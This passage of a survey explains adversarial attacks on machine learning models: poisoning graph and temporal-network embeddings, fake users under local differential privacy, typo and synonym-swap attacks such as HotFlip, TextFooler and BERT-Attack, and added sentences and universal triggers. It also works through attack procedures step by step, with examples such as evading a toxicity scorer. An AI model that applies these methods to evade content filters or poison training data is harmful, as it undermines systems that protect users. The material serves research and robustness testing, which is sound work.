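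$$L = \sqrt{\sum_{p > K} \sigma_p^2} .$$

This formula gives the loss that retraining would produce, without the need to retrain. If the singular values are 5, 3, 2 and 1, and $K$ is 2, the loss is $\sqrt{4+1} \approx 2.2$. If a change to the network made them 4, 3, 3 and 2, the loss would rise to $\sqrt{9+4} \approx 3.6$. The attacker looks for flips that spread the network's structure over more patterns than the embeddings can hold.

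Recomputing the singular values for every possible flip would still take too long, so Bojchevski and Günnemann estimate them from the eigenvalues of the random walk. These are the numbers $\lambda$ for which some vector $u$ satisfies $Au = \lambda Du$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each node's number of neighbours. With $u$ scaled so that $u^\top D u = 1$, flipping the link between $i$ and $j$ changes $\lambda$ by approximately

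$$\Delta\lambda \approx (1 - 2A_{ij})\big(2u_i u_j - \lambda(u_i^2 + u_j^2)\big).$$

The factor in front is +1 for an added link and −1 for a removed one, as in the gradient estimate for links. The term $2u_iu_j$ comes from the link itself, and the rest comes from the change in the two neighbour counts. For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8 and $u_i$ is 0.1. Adding the link raises $\lambda$ by 0.004 if $u_j$ is also 0.1, but lowers it by 0.036 if $u_j$ is −0.1. Such an eigenvector often has positive entries in one community and negative entries in another, so a link between communities can change $\lambda$ much more than a link within one.

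The attack computes this change for all the eigenvalues, uses the results to estimate the new loss, and selects the flips with the highest estimates. The method is approximate because it leaves out a logarithm that DeepWalk's matrix contains, replaces the singular values with upper bounds, and considers only a random sample of 20,000 links to add. Even so, on 20,000 candidate flips in Cora, its estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the fully recomputed loss. Estimates from an ordinary gradient had a correlation of only 0.11, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and flipping a link is a large change.

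Calculating the eigenvalue changes takes a few seconds. Recomputing the exact eigenvalues during the attack did not help, whereas recomputing the gradient after each flip had more than tripled IGA's success rate.

### What poisoning did to link prediction

To attack chosen links, Bojchevski and Günnemann estimate how each flip would change the embeddings rather than the overall loss, using a similar formula for the eigenvectors. They then predict the links from the estimated embeddings and select the flips that most reduce average precision, which is high when real links rank above absent ones. The targets were a random 10% of the real links and three times as many absent ones, none of which the attacker could flip directly. After choosing the flips, the researchers retrained DeepWalk on the altered network and measured the actual result.

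On Cora, flipping about 1,000 of the roughly 8,000 links (about 12.5%) reduced link prediction performance by almost 10%. Removing links did more damage than adding them. The attack did significantly better than random flips and simple rules based on how connected the nodes were, but it needed all those flips to disturb the predictions for about 800 real links and 2,400 absent ones. Someone like Ana, who wants to hide only her friendship with Ben, would do better to drop the friends they share.

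This attacker knows the whole network and the embedding method. Bojchevski and Günnemann found that the altered networks also harmed other models, including node2vec and a graph convolutional network. However, they tested this on node classification rather than link prediction. In node classification, the model assigns each paper to a subject area. With 500 links removed from Cora, the classification score fell by 5.2% for DeepWalk, 3.5% for node2vec and 2.3% for the graph convolutional network.

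*Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018), which appeared a month later, does use link prediction as its task. It considers integrity attacks, which target particular predictions, and availability attacks, which make the model worse overall. It also reports that networks altered to attack one embedding method work against others.

### When links have dates

Many networks are records of events, such as messages or payments, each with two participants and a time. TGN, a widely used temporal graph neural network, predicts who will interact next. It keeps a memory vector for each node and updates it after each of that node's interactions. A false message from Ana to a stranger changes both people's memory vectors, and the error can spread when either of them contacts someone else, though later genuine messages can dilute it.

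An attacker on such a network therefore has to choose when to act as well as which nodes to connect. A burst of false messages at night, or a message from an account that has been silent for a year, would be easy to notice. The attacker also can't foresee later genuine events, which may weaken or strengthen the attack's effect.

*Spear and Shield* (Lee, Lee and Shin, 2023) introduced T-Spear, an attack that adds false interactions before training. The attacker doesn't know the victim model's design or parameters, so it trains a TGN as a substitute. T-Spear first draws a time for each false interaction from the distribution of genuine times. It then considers only nodes that took part in the most recent interactions, and connects pairs that the substitute rates as very unlikely. Always choosing the least likely pairs would use a few nodes repeatedly, so T-Spear matches nodes in rounds, using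 each node at most once per round, and limits the number of rounds.

Lee and colleagues measured performance by mean reciprocal rank. For each real interaction, the model ranks the true partner against 100 random alternatives. A true partner ranked first scores 100, second 50 and tenth 10, and the measure is the average score. When the researchers added false interactions equal to 30% of the number of real ones, TGN's score fell from 80.5 to 60.0 on a record of Wikipedia edits and from 61.8 to 48.2 on a record of students using an online course. On UCI, a network of messages between students at Irvine, it fell only from 44.2 to 41.6.

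Much of this damage comes from the sheer number of false interactions. Averaged over four datasets and four models, T-Spear lowered the score by 18.9% of its original value, while the same number of random interactions lowered it by 14.7%. Lee and colleagues also gave the attacker unusually good access, letting it see the whole record, including the part reserved for testing. They inserted false interactions into that part too, so the results combine poisoning with evasion.

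### Poisoning without a substitute model

The attack in *LoReTTA* (November 2025) needs no substitute model and uses only the training data, which is the first 70% of the record. It removes interactions that seem important, then replaces each one with a false interaction between two nodes that have never interacted. It can use any of 16 simple rules to choose which interactions to remove. Some rules score single interactions, for example by how well connected the two nodes are. Others select interactions from moments when the ranking of influential nodes changes sharply.

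Like T-Spear, LoReTTA requires false interactions to follow the genuine distribution of times and involve recently active nodes. It replaces T-Spear's limit on changes per node with a stricter rule that each node should keep about the same number of interactions. The fourth constraint is a budget, which in the main tests is 30% of the interactions. The paper describes this budget as covering removals and insertions together, but the procedure removes the full 30% and then inserts a replacement for each removed interaction. If the experiments followed the procedure, LoReTTA made twice as many changes as the attacks that only add interactions.

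The datasets were the Wikipedia edits, the UCI messages, the online course and 125,235 emails between employees of the energy company Enron. The table gives TGN's mean reciprocal rank. This time every attack, including T-Spear, altered only the training data.

| Attack | Wikipedia | UCI | Online course | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 44.2 | 61.8 | 27.9 |
| Random additions | 69.8 | 30.9 | 31.9 | 27.6 |
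| T-Spear | 69.8 | 30.9 | 32.1 | 27.2 |
| LoReTTA, random removals | 62.1 | 17.4 | 29.1 | 27.5 |
| LoReTTA, best removal rule | 54.1 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 12.3 |

T-Spear did no better than random additions against TGN once it lost access to the rest of the record. LoReTTA's best rule lowered the score by 12 to 16 points more than random additions did on every dataset. On the UCI messages, choosing the removals at random worked almost as well as the best rule, but the choice mattered much more for the online course and the Enron emails. The best rule differed between datasets, so an attacker who can't test the model wouldn't know which one to pick.

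*LoReTTA* reports an average degradation of 29.47% across four datasets and four models, but this figure is the mean of four percentage-point drops, one per dataset, for TGN alone. One of those drops, 31.5 points on Wikipedia, comes from a baseline that only removes interactions. LoReTTA's own best result on Wikipedia is about 26 points, and using it lowers the mean to about 28. Relative to the original scores, LoReTTA's best results against TGN are a loss of about a third on Wikipedia and more than half on each of the other datasets.

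Even these losses are uncertain, because the scores without an attack may not be comparable with the scores under attack. For Wikipedia, UCI and the online course, the scores without an attack match those of Lee and colleagues to the last digit, including the variation between runs, so they probably come from that earlier study. Part of the drop could therefore reflect differences between the two set-ups. Random additions lowered TGN's score on the online course by 6 points in the earlier study and by 30 in this one, although the later study altered less of the data. On Enron, baselines that only removed interactions raised TGN's score from 27.9 to between 41 and 54, which is hard to explain as the effect of an attack. The comparison between LoReTTA and random additions is more reliable than the absolute losses, though the doubt about the budget still applies.

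*LoReTTA* also describes the attack as undetectable, because none of four anomaly detectors scored above 0.7 on both precision and recall. That standard is lenient. With one removal rule on the UCI data, a detector that fell short of it still found 84% of the altered interactions, and 65% of its alarms were correct. Evidently, matching the usual times and link counts doesn't fully hide the changes.

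"Black-box" describes what this attacker knows about the model and implies little about access to the data. The UCI training record contains about 42,000 messages, so a 30% budget means removing more than 12,000, most of them between other people. An outsider with a few fake accounts could insert some false messages but could not delete genuine ones. The attack suits someone who can alter the stored record, such as an employee or a company that supplies the data.

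### Fake users and local privacy

Some systems protect their users by never collecting accurate personal data. Under local differential privacy, each user's device adds random noise to the data before sending it to the server. A privacy parameter $\epsilon$ limits how much a report can reveal. For any two possible true values $x$ and $x'$ and any report $y$, the randomising procedure $M$ must satisfy

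$$\Pr[M(x) = y] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') = y] .$$

In one scheme, the device reports only +1 or −1. With $\epsilon = 1$, a user at the top of the scale has a 73% probability of reporting +1, and a user at the bottom has a 27% probability, so one report reveals little about the user. The server averages the reports from each person's neighbours, which cancels much of the noise, and trains a graph neural network on the averages.

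*Devil's Hand* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) attacks this arrangement with fake users. A fake user can always send the most extreme report allowed instead of adding noise honestly. The server can't reject a report just for being extreme, because an honest user could have sent it by chance. The attacker knows the privacy settings, which are public, but nothing about the model or the people targeted. The attack requires each target to accept only one fake friend.

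Stronger privacy can make the attack more powerful, because more noise widens the range of permitted reports. In another scheme, where true values lie between −1 and 1, reports can range from −1.3 to 1.3 if $\epsilon$ is 4, and from −4.1 to 4.1 if $\epsilon$ is 1. Suppose Ana's four friends send reports that average zero. If she accepts a fake friend who reports 4.1, the average of the five becomes 0.82, close to the maximum true value of 1. If she had 50 friends instead, the same fake friend would shift the average by only 0.08.

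He and colleagues tested the attack on six real networks, with three privacy schemes and three kinds of graph neural network. They report that it harms both node classification and link prediction, but they define the attacker's objective by node classification error. The attack distorts what the server learns about the targets and, through them, their neighbours. It doesn't select a particular link to hide or create, so it would be more useful to someone who wants to degrade a recommender than to Sammy.

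## Changing characters and words

The author of a message can change any character in it, whereas a member of a social network controls only a few of the network's links. The difficulty is fooling the model without spoiling the message. Ebrahimi describes an early white-box attack, published by Papernot and co-workers in 2016, which added noise to a word's embedding and then replaced the word with one whose embedding was close to the result. The attack fooled the classifier, but it also turned "I wouldn't rent this" into "Excellent wouldn't rent this".

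Later attacks keep the text readable by either changing a letter or two, which readers can usually overlook, or replacing words with near-synonyms. The best-known ones appeared between late 2017 and 2020. Their scores are now outdated because the targets were small neural networks and early versions of BERT, but researchers still use the procedures and ran some of them again in 2025 and 2026.

### Flipping letters with the gradient

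HotFlip, the white-box attack described earlier, needs the text, its correct label and the model's parameters. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it mainly on a classifier that reads news stories letter by letter and sorts them into four topics. The attack can insert or delete letters as well as swap them, and it uses gradient estimates to choose among these changes. Deleting a letter moves the rest of the word one place to the left, so HotFlip treats a deletion as a series of $N$ swaps and divides the estimate by $\sqrt{2N}$, the length of the corresponding vector. Otherwise, a change near the start of a long word would look more powerful just because it moves more letters.

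A beam search of width 10 combines the changes. It stops when the classifier gives a wrong label with the required confidence or the attack has altered 10% of the characters. For a text of 200 characters, the attack makes at most 20 changes and needs at most about 200 forward and 200 backward passes.

One story reported that the South African township of Soweto was marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". The classifier labelled it world news with 57% confidence. When "mood" was changed to "mooP", the classifier labelled the story science and technology with 95% confidence. Changing "township" to "townshiq" did not change the label.

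On average, HotFlip altered 4.18% of the characters to get a wrong label with at least 50% confidence. It succeeded on more than 90% of the stories even when the wrong label had to reach 90% confidence. The attack allowed only changes that produced non-words, so "mood" could not become "moon". Crowd workers sorted the altered stories almost as accurately as the originals, with a median accuracy of 85.71% compared with 87.49%.

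Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried the method on whole words, using a classifier of one-sentence film reviews. Each substitute had to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original word, and the attack did not replace very common words such as "the". With one or two swaps per review, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly. In one of them, the attack changed "good" to "terrific" in a review that praised only the film's title, and the model classified the whole review as positive.

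### Misspellings without a gradient

An attacker who can query the model can find a damaging typo without using gradients. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, allowed four kinds of edit: swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, adding one, or replacing one with its neighbour on the keyboard. They didn't allow changes to the first or last letter of a word, to very common words, or to words of fewer than four letters. These limits come from psychological research that found people can read words with jumbled middles.

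The attack tries every permitted edit until one changes the label. If none does, it keeps the edit that lowered the model's confidence most and tries every edit on the remaining words. The table shows the accuracy of four models in telling positive from negative film reviews.

| What the model reads | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Single characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
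| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Pieces of words (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

Two typos per review were enough to bring every model below the accuracy of random guessing, which is about 50%. The edits made almost no difference to readers, who recognized the original sentiment in 48 of 50 attacked reviews that a model had misclassified, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

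After one edit, the model that reads whole words lost the smallest share of its accuracy, about a quarter, while BERT lost half. This happened even though models that read characters or pieces of words can still use the unchanged parts of a misspelled word. Pruthi and colleagues explain the result by how many different inputs an attacker can create for each model. Under their rules, "beautiful" has six possible swaps, seven deletions and about 200 insertions of a single letter. A model with a fixed list of words turns nearly all of these into the same "unknown word" token, so the attacker can remove the word's meaning but do little else. For a model that reads characters or pieces, each misspelling is a different input, and one of them may lead to a wrong answer. Insertions offer the most options and also did the most damage. A single insertion lowered BERT's accuracy to 46.2%, compared with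 64.1% for a single swap.

The number of options also means that the attack requires many queries. A review with eight words as long as "beautiful" could take around 2,000 queries for the first edit alone. Pruthi and colleagues describe their results as a worst case, since a real attacker may get only a few tries.

### What a model makes of a typo

BERT's vocabulary contains common words as single tokens and builds rarer ones from pieces. Suppose "dreadful" is a single token whose embedding reflects the many negative reviews it appeared in during training. The misspelling "draedful" isn't in the vocabulary, so the tokeniser might split it into "dra", "ed" and "ful". The model learned the embeddings of those pieces from other words, such as "drastic" and "hopeful". It has to recover "dreadful" from three tokens that rarely or never appeared together in training.

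Models that read text character by character have a similar problem. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked up the words whose internal vectors were most similar to that of a misspelled word. The closest to "loral", a misspelling of "local", were "moral" and "coral", and the closest to "taln", a misspelling of "talk", were "tall" and "tale". The original word was not among the nearest in either case. A human reader of "the loral council" uses the rest of the sentence to correct the error.

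Ebrahimi recounts that in 2017 Hosseini and co-workers also found this weakness in a commercial system, Google's Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity. A comment that called its reader an idiot scored 84%, but the score fell to 20% when the word was spelled "idiiot".

### Breeding altered reviews

Spell checkers can catch many typos, so other attacks use only correctly spelled words. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used a genetic algorithm that needs only the model's output scores. It starts from a text that the model classifies correctly and makes 60 copies, changing one word in each.

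The attack randomly picks a word to change, favouring words with many close neighbours in a set of embeddings. Ordinary embeddings often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together because they appear in similar sentences, so Alzantot and colleagues used embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. The attack takes up to eight of the word's neighbours, uses a language model to keep the four that fit best in the sentence, and chooses the one that most raises the score of the wrong label.

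Each later generation keeps the best copy and fills the other 59 places by combining pairs of copies, favouring those with high scores for the wrong label. The attack then changes one more word in each new copy. The search ends when a copy gets the wrong label. It fails if this takes more than 20 generations or requires changing more than 20% of the words in a film review.

Alzantot and colleagues took the reviews from IMDB, a film website, and shortened them to 100 words. They attacked an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. The attack changed the model's label for 97% of 1,000 reviews, altering 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version, which changed one word after another without a population, succeeded on only 52% and altered more words. In one negative review, the attack replaced "terrible acting" with "horrific acting" and made similar changes elsewhere,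 and the model classified the altered review as positive.

The second task was textual entailment, where a model is given two sentences and classifies whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change only the second sentence and tried to turn "implies" into "contradicts" or the reverse. For example, the first sentence says a runner in purple "strives for the finish line", and the second says a runner wants to head for it. When the attack replaced "runner" with "racer" in the second sentence, the model classified the pair as a contradiction. The attack succeeded 70% of the time. It could change at most 25% of the words in the second sentence, which was usually no more than two words because these sentences average nine.

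Twenty volunteers then judged the sentiment of 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. This figure is a share of individual answers, although some summaries, including the paper's abstract, describe it as a share of the examples. The volunteers didn't label the unaltered reviews, so it is unclear how many of the mismatches the edits caused. They also compared each altered review with its original on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call this a small difference, although it is closer to the middle of the scale than to "very similar".

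They also tried to make the model more robust by adding 1,000 altered reviews, with their correct labels, to the 25,000 training reviews. The retrained model classified nearly all the altered training reviews correctly, but it was no harder to attack on new reviews. The model had apparently memorised the examples without learning to ignore such changes.

### TextFooler on an invented review

The genetic attack uses many queries on words that hardly affect the model's prediction. TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, starts with the words that affect the prediction most. Like the genetic attack, it needs a text, its correct label and the model's confidence scores.

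The review and scores in this example are invented. The model classifies the review "The plot is dull and the acting feels lifeless" as negative, with a score of 0.94.

TextFooler first ranks the words by how much the score falls when each one is deleted. Deleting "dull" lowers the score by 0.33, to 0.61, and deleting "lifeless" lowers it by 0.24, to 0.70. Deleting "plot", "feels" or "acting" lowers it by 0.04 or less. If a deletion had changed the label, TextFooler would also have added the rise in the new label's score, which doubles the word's importance when there are only two labels. It then removes very common words such as "the" and "is", which leaves "dull", "lifeless", "plot", "feels" and "acting", in that order.

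For each word on the list, the attack collects up to 50 close neighbours from the same synonym embeddings that the genetic attack uses. It discards candidates with a different part of speech, then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a second model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to measure how similar the result is to the original. In this example, the similarity must be at least 0.85.

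| Word | Candidate | Similarity | Negative score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | dullness | – | – | Rejected: noun |
| dull | blunt | 0.78 | – | Rejected: meaning too different |
| dull | boring | 0.96 | 0.95 | Passes, but doesn't help |
| dull | tedious | 0.94 | 0.90 | Passes, small fall |
| dull | bland | 0.93 | 0.72 | Chosen: lowest score |
| lifeless | inanimate | 0.88 | 0.41 | Changes the label |
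| lifeless | listless | 0.91 | 0.46 | Chosen: changes the label, most similar |

"Blunt" is a synonym of "dull" when the subject is a knife, and it might well have fooled the model, but TextFooler doesn't try it because the similarity is too low. None of the other substitutes for "dull" changes the label, so TextFooler picks the one with the lowest negative score, "bland", and moves on to "lifeless". Two substitutes for "lifeless", "listless" and "inanimate", bring the negative score below 0.5. Because both change the label, TextFooler chooses the more similar one, "listless", although "inanimate" would have lowered the score further. The model classifies the resulting review, "The plot is bland and the acting feels listless", as positive with a score of 0.54.

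The attack stops as soon as the label changes, or when it has no words left to try. Here it took 15 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and five for the substitutes. It changed two of the nine words, or 22%.

Real attacks on one-sentence film reviews took more queries. Against BERT, TextFooler used 166 queries on average and changed 16.7% of the words, which is three or four words in a 20-word review. This lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. Without the similarity check, accuracy fell to 6.2% with an average of 131 queries, but the substitutes then included words such as "diction" for "expressive".

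The similarity check may also be looser than the written description suggests. In that description, the attack compares each new version with the original text, as in the example, but in the pseudocode it compares each new version with the one that already contains the earlier swaps, so several small shifts in meaning could add up without any of them failing the check.

Jin and colleagues found that the ranking was essential. When they changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the reviews correctly. In the search comparison described earlier, Yoo and co-workers found that random order succeeded almost as often as ranking. The results probably differ because Jin and colleagues fixed the number of changes, whereas an attack without such a limit can keep going until it reaches the important words. The ranking therefore helps most when the attacker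 wants to change as little as possible.

### Substitutes that fit the sentence

TextFooler takes its candidate words from a fixed list of neighbours and checks whether they fit the sentence only later. In one example, it replaced "show" with "testify", which is close to a different sense of "show", and produced "One man testify the ransom money to the other". *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a language model to propose words that already fit the sentence. BERT was originally trained to fill in hidden words, so it can suggest likely words for any position in a text. The attack uses this original version of BERT against models that have been further trained as classifiers.

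BERT-Attack also needs the text, its label and the target's scores. It ranks words much as TextFooler does, but replaces each word with a placeholder instead of deleting it, and it considers only a set percentage of the words, starting from the top of the ranking. It then passes the complete text through BERT once and takes the most likely words at every position as possible replacements. Keeping the original words visible in this step tends to produce suggestions closer to them in meaning. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT might just as well suggest "dog".

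A rare word may consist of several tokens, in which case the attack has to combine the suggestions for each token. Ten suggestions for each of three tokens give 1,000 combinations, and the attack keeps those that BERT scores as most fluent. For sentiment tasks, it also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, because "good" and "bad" fit equally well into most sentences about films. It then tries the candidates for one word at a time until the label changes or no words are left. If no candidate for a word changes the label, it keeps the best one and moves on to the next word.

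Li and colleagues tested the attack against BERT classifiers alongside the two earlier ones. Before the attacks, the classifiers were 90.9% accurate on IMDB reviews, which average 215 words, and 95.6% accurate on Yelp reviews, which average 157 words.

| Attack | IMDB: accuracy left | Words changed | Queries | Yelp: accuracy left | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 |
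| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |

BERT-Attack was slightly more successful than TextFooler and used fewer than half as many queries. On Yelp, ranking the words takes about 157 queries, so BERT-Attack needed only about 116 more to find working substitutes. The genetic attack did much worse here than in its original test, but the target was a stronger model and the reviews were longer. The genetic attack's IMDB figure comes from a sample of only 50 reviews.

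In one IMDB review, changing only "story" to "plot" switched the label from negative to positive. In another, "highly recommend" became "inordinately recommend", and the label went from positive to negative. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some substitutes are unrelated to the original word or mean the opposite, and later studies have questioned how often such edits preserve the meaning.

### Why a few words are enough

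On fake-news articles averaging 885 words, BERT-Attack changed 1.1% of the text, or about ten words, and lowered BERT's accuracy from 97.8% to 15.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that the model, unlike a human reader, bases its decision on a few words. The results only partly support this. An attacker who searches for the right few words can change the decision by changing them, but the model may still use the rest of the text.

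In an example from Jin and colleagues, a negative film review described characters in "impossibly contrived situations" who were "totally estranged from reality". The attack replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the LSTM classified the review as positive. This may be because critics often use "contrived" as a complaint, so a model can learn to treat the word as evidence of a bad review. "Engineered" means nearly the same here, but it is rare in film reviews and lacks that association. Readers understand the complaint from the whole sentence, including "impossibly" and "estranged from reality".

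The change from "good" to "terrific" fits the same explanation. If the model roughly adds up the positive and negative words, a stronger positive word can outweigh the criticism, even if that word describes something unimportant.

Some labels may be harder to change because they don't depend on just a few words. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the model classify a real news article as fake, but much harder to make it classify a fake one as real, which is what an attacker who wants to spread false stories needs to do.

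Models also rely on different words. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an LSTM, compared with 90.9% of unaltered reviews. Attacks transferred better in textual entailment, where examples built against another network lowered BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 59.3%. Someone attacking a review classifier therefore needs to query the target itself, or at least a very similar model.

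### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Arabic gives an attacker options that English lacks. Everyday Arabic usually leaves out short vowels, but writers can add them as small marks above or below the letters. Many letters differ only in the number or position of their dots, and spelling varies between dialects. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, used all three features to attack five models that classify tweets as positive or negative. They also replaced words with suggestions from AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT, and replaced conjunctions with similar ones. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy after the attack.

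| Model | No attack | Vowel marks | Look-alike letters | Dialect spelling | Word swaps | Conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94 | 2 | 0 | 91 | 81 | 36 |
| CAMeLBERT | 95 | 15 | 17 | 64 | 70.7 | 73.5 |
| MARBERT | 99 | 94 | 86 | 97 | 60 | 97.5 |
| mBERT | 87 | 45 | 48 | 65 | 47.8 | 83 |
| XLM-T | 94 | 65 | 73 | 80 | 50 | 55 |

The same edits ruined AraBERT's performance but barely affected MARBERT's. AraBERT learned mainly from formal written Arabic, whereas MARBERT's training data included tweets in many dialects, often mixed with other scripts. Alajmi and colleagues think this messier text made MARBERT more robust. But dialect data doesn't always help, since CAMeLBERT also learned from dialects and lost the most accuracy to dialect spellings.

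The vowel marks are a less serious threat than they appear from the figures. The original tweets contained none, so a site could undo this attack completely by deleting all such marks before classifying a tweet. Replacing letters with look-alikes is harder to reverse, because the wrong letter may form another real word.

The word swaps are difficult to interpret. Edits made up 82% of the text in the tweets altered to fool XLM-T and 81% in those altered to fool MARBERT, whereas BERT-Attack changed about 4% of the words in English reviews. A tweet so heavily edited may no longer express the same opinion, so a different label could be correct. Alajmi and colleagues checked the meaning with automatic similarity scores, which were low for many of these tweets.

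In *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) test attacks on five models with the same basic design as BERT. They call the models large language models, but the largest has 250 million parameters and one is the original BERT, so the results provide little evidence about larger language models. TextFooler fooled BERT in 45 of 48 attempts, changing 22% of the words and using 48 queries on average. It never fooled Flan-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, and BERT-Attack never fooled RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training.

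The two perfect defence records come from very few attempts. One of the study's tables lists seven attacks on RoBERTa, but the accuracy in another would imply only four. There seem to have been about seven on Flan-T5 as well. An attack that works a third of the time would fail seven times in a row about 6% of the time. Before any attack, BERT classified only 48% of the film reviews correctly, no better than guessing, and the other two models were right 35% of the time or less, so something was probably wrong with the set-up.

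Attacks on RoBERTa used 240 queries on average, and Gidatkar and colleagues also conclude from this that robust models need a lot of computing power. But the attacker makes those queries, and a model that takes more of them to fool doesn't need more computing power to answer each one.

An attacker could use TextFooler or BERT-Attack on a much larger language model that has been prompted to label a text. If the service reports the probability of each possible next token, the attacker can use the probability of the answer "negative" as the score. If it returns only the answer, the attacker has no score for ranking the words, but can get a rough one by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers, provided they vary. For a 200-word review, 20 repetitions per deleted word would take 4,000 queries before the first swap.

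## Adding sentences, trigger phrases and planted documents

Misspellings and synonym swaps change words already in a text. An attacker can instead add text, such as a sentence at the end of a paragraph, a phrase in front of a review, or a document in a collection that a search engine covers.

### A sentence that almost answers the question

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) attacked models that answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The questions came from SQuAD, a dataset in which every answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. Jia and Liang argued that most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so they left the original text unchanged and added a sentence that did not contradict the correct answer.

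Their main attack, AddSent, builds this sentence from the question. One of their examples is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. AddSent replaces nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. About 50 grammar rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
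4. Crowd workers correct the grammar, and other workers discard any sentence that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

This leaves up to five versions of the sentence. AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, picks one at random, so it needs no access to the model.

AddAny adds ten words without regard for grammar. It starts with random common words and goes through the positions one at a time. In each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word from the question, and keeps whichever most lowers the model's expected score. The result is gibberish full of words from the question. AddAny needs the model's probabilities for different answers, and it can use thousands of queries per question. AddCommon works the same way but tries only common words.

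The table gives the average F1 score of four models. F1 gives partial credit when the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Attack | What it adds | Access to the model | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 75.7% |
| AddOneSent | A sentence resembling the question | None | about 43% |
| AddSent | The most harmful of up to five such sentences | A few queries | 31.3% |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Many queries, with probabilities | 46.1% |
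| AddAny | Ten words, some from the question | Many queries, with probabilities | 6.7% |

Jia and Liang also ran AddSent on twelve other models. Across all sixteen, the average fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. When AddSent made one of the four main models fail, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

People scored 92.6% on the original paragraphs, 89.2% with AddOneSent and 79.5% with AddSent. The AddSent score is lower partly because it counts the worst result from up to five groups of people, any of which may make a mistake on a given question. Jia and Liang read 100 of the sentences that had made one model answer incorrectly, and found only one that a reader could take as an answer to the question.

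### Too sensitive or too stable

Most attacks on images work because the model is too sensitive and changes its answer when nothing important has changed. Synonym swaps exploit the same weakness in text models. Jia and Liang argue that AddSent exploits the opposite weakness, which they call overstability, where the model fails to react to a change that matters. A sentence about NBC's foreign distribution can't answer a question about ABC's domestic distribution, but the two share most of their words, and the model treats them as a match.

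Question length supports this explanation. Of the questions on which one model resisted AddSent, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those on which it failed. Changing a word or two in a short question leaves little of the original wording for the model to match.

Training a model to give the same answer after small changes to its input makes it less sensitive to those changes, but doesn't teach it to notice a different name. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) trained BERT on inputs with small changes chosen using the gradient. The model did better on AddSent, but largely because it had become better at answering questions in general.

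Jia and Liang trained a model on sentences generated by AddSent, which raised its score under AddSent from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2%, compared with 34.3% without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

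AddSent's sentences transferred well between models, but AddAny's gibberish did not. The BiDAF model scored 34.3% on AddSent sentences chosen to fool it and 40.3% on those chosen to fool a different model. With AddAny, the corresponding scores were 4.8% and 57.1%. AddSent may transfer because many models rely on matching words, whereas a particular string of gibberish exploits the details of one model.

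### One phrase for many inputs

AddSent and AddAny need a new addition for every question, while a universal trigger is a single phrase that an attacker can add to any input. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) came close to this with phrases that had no content but contained words the model relied on too heavily. Four such phrases together cut a question-answering model's accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Similar phrases made of words the model mostly ignored cut it only to 27.1%.

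Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, automated the search. They looked for the trigger $t$ that minimises the average loss

$$\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,J\big(f(t \oplus x),\, \tilde y\big)\big],$$

where $x$ is a text from the dataset $D$, $t \oplus x$ is that text with the trigger in front, and $\tilde y$ is the answer the attacker wants.

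The search starts with a phrase such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts. It averages the gradients over the batch and uses HotFlip's estimate to find promising replacements for each word. It then tests those replacements on the batch, keeps the best ones and repeats. Averaging favours words that work on many texts. If one swap lowers the loss by 0.5 on one review but raises it by 0.2 on two others, the average fall is only about 0.03. A swap that lowers the loss by 0.1 on all three is better.

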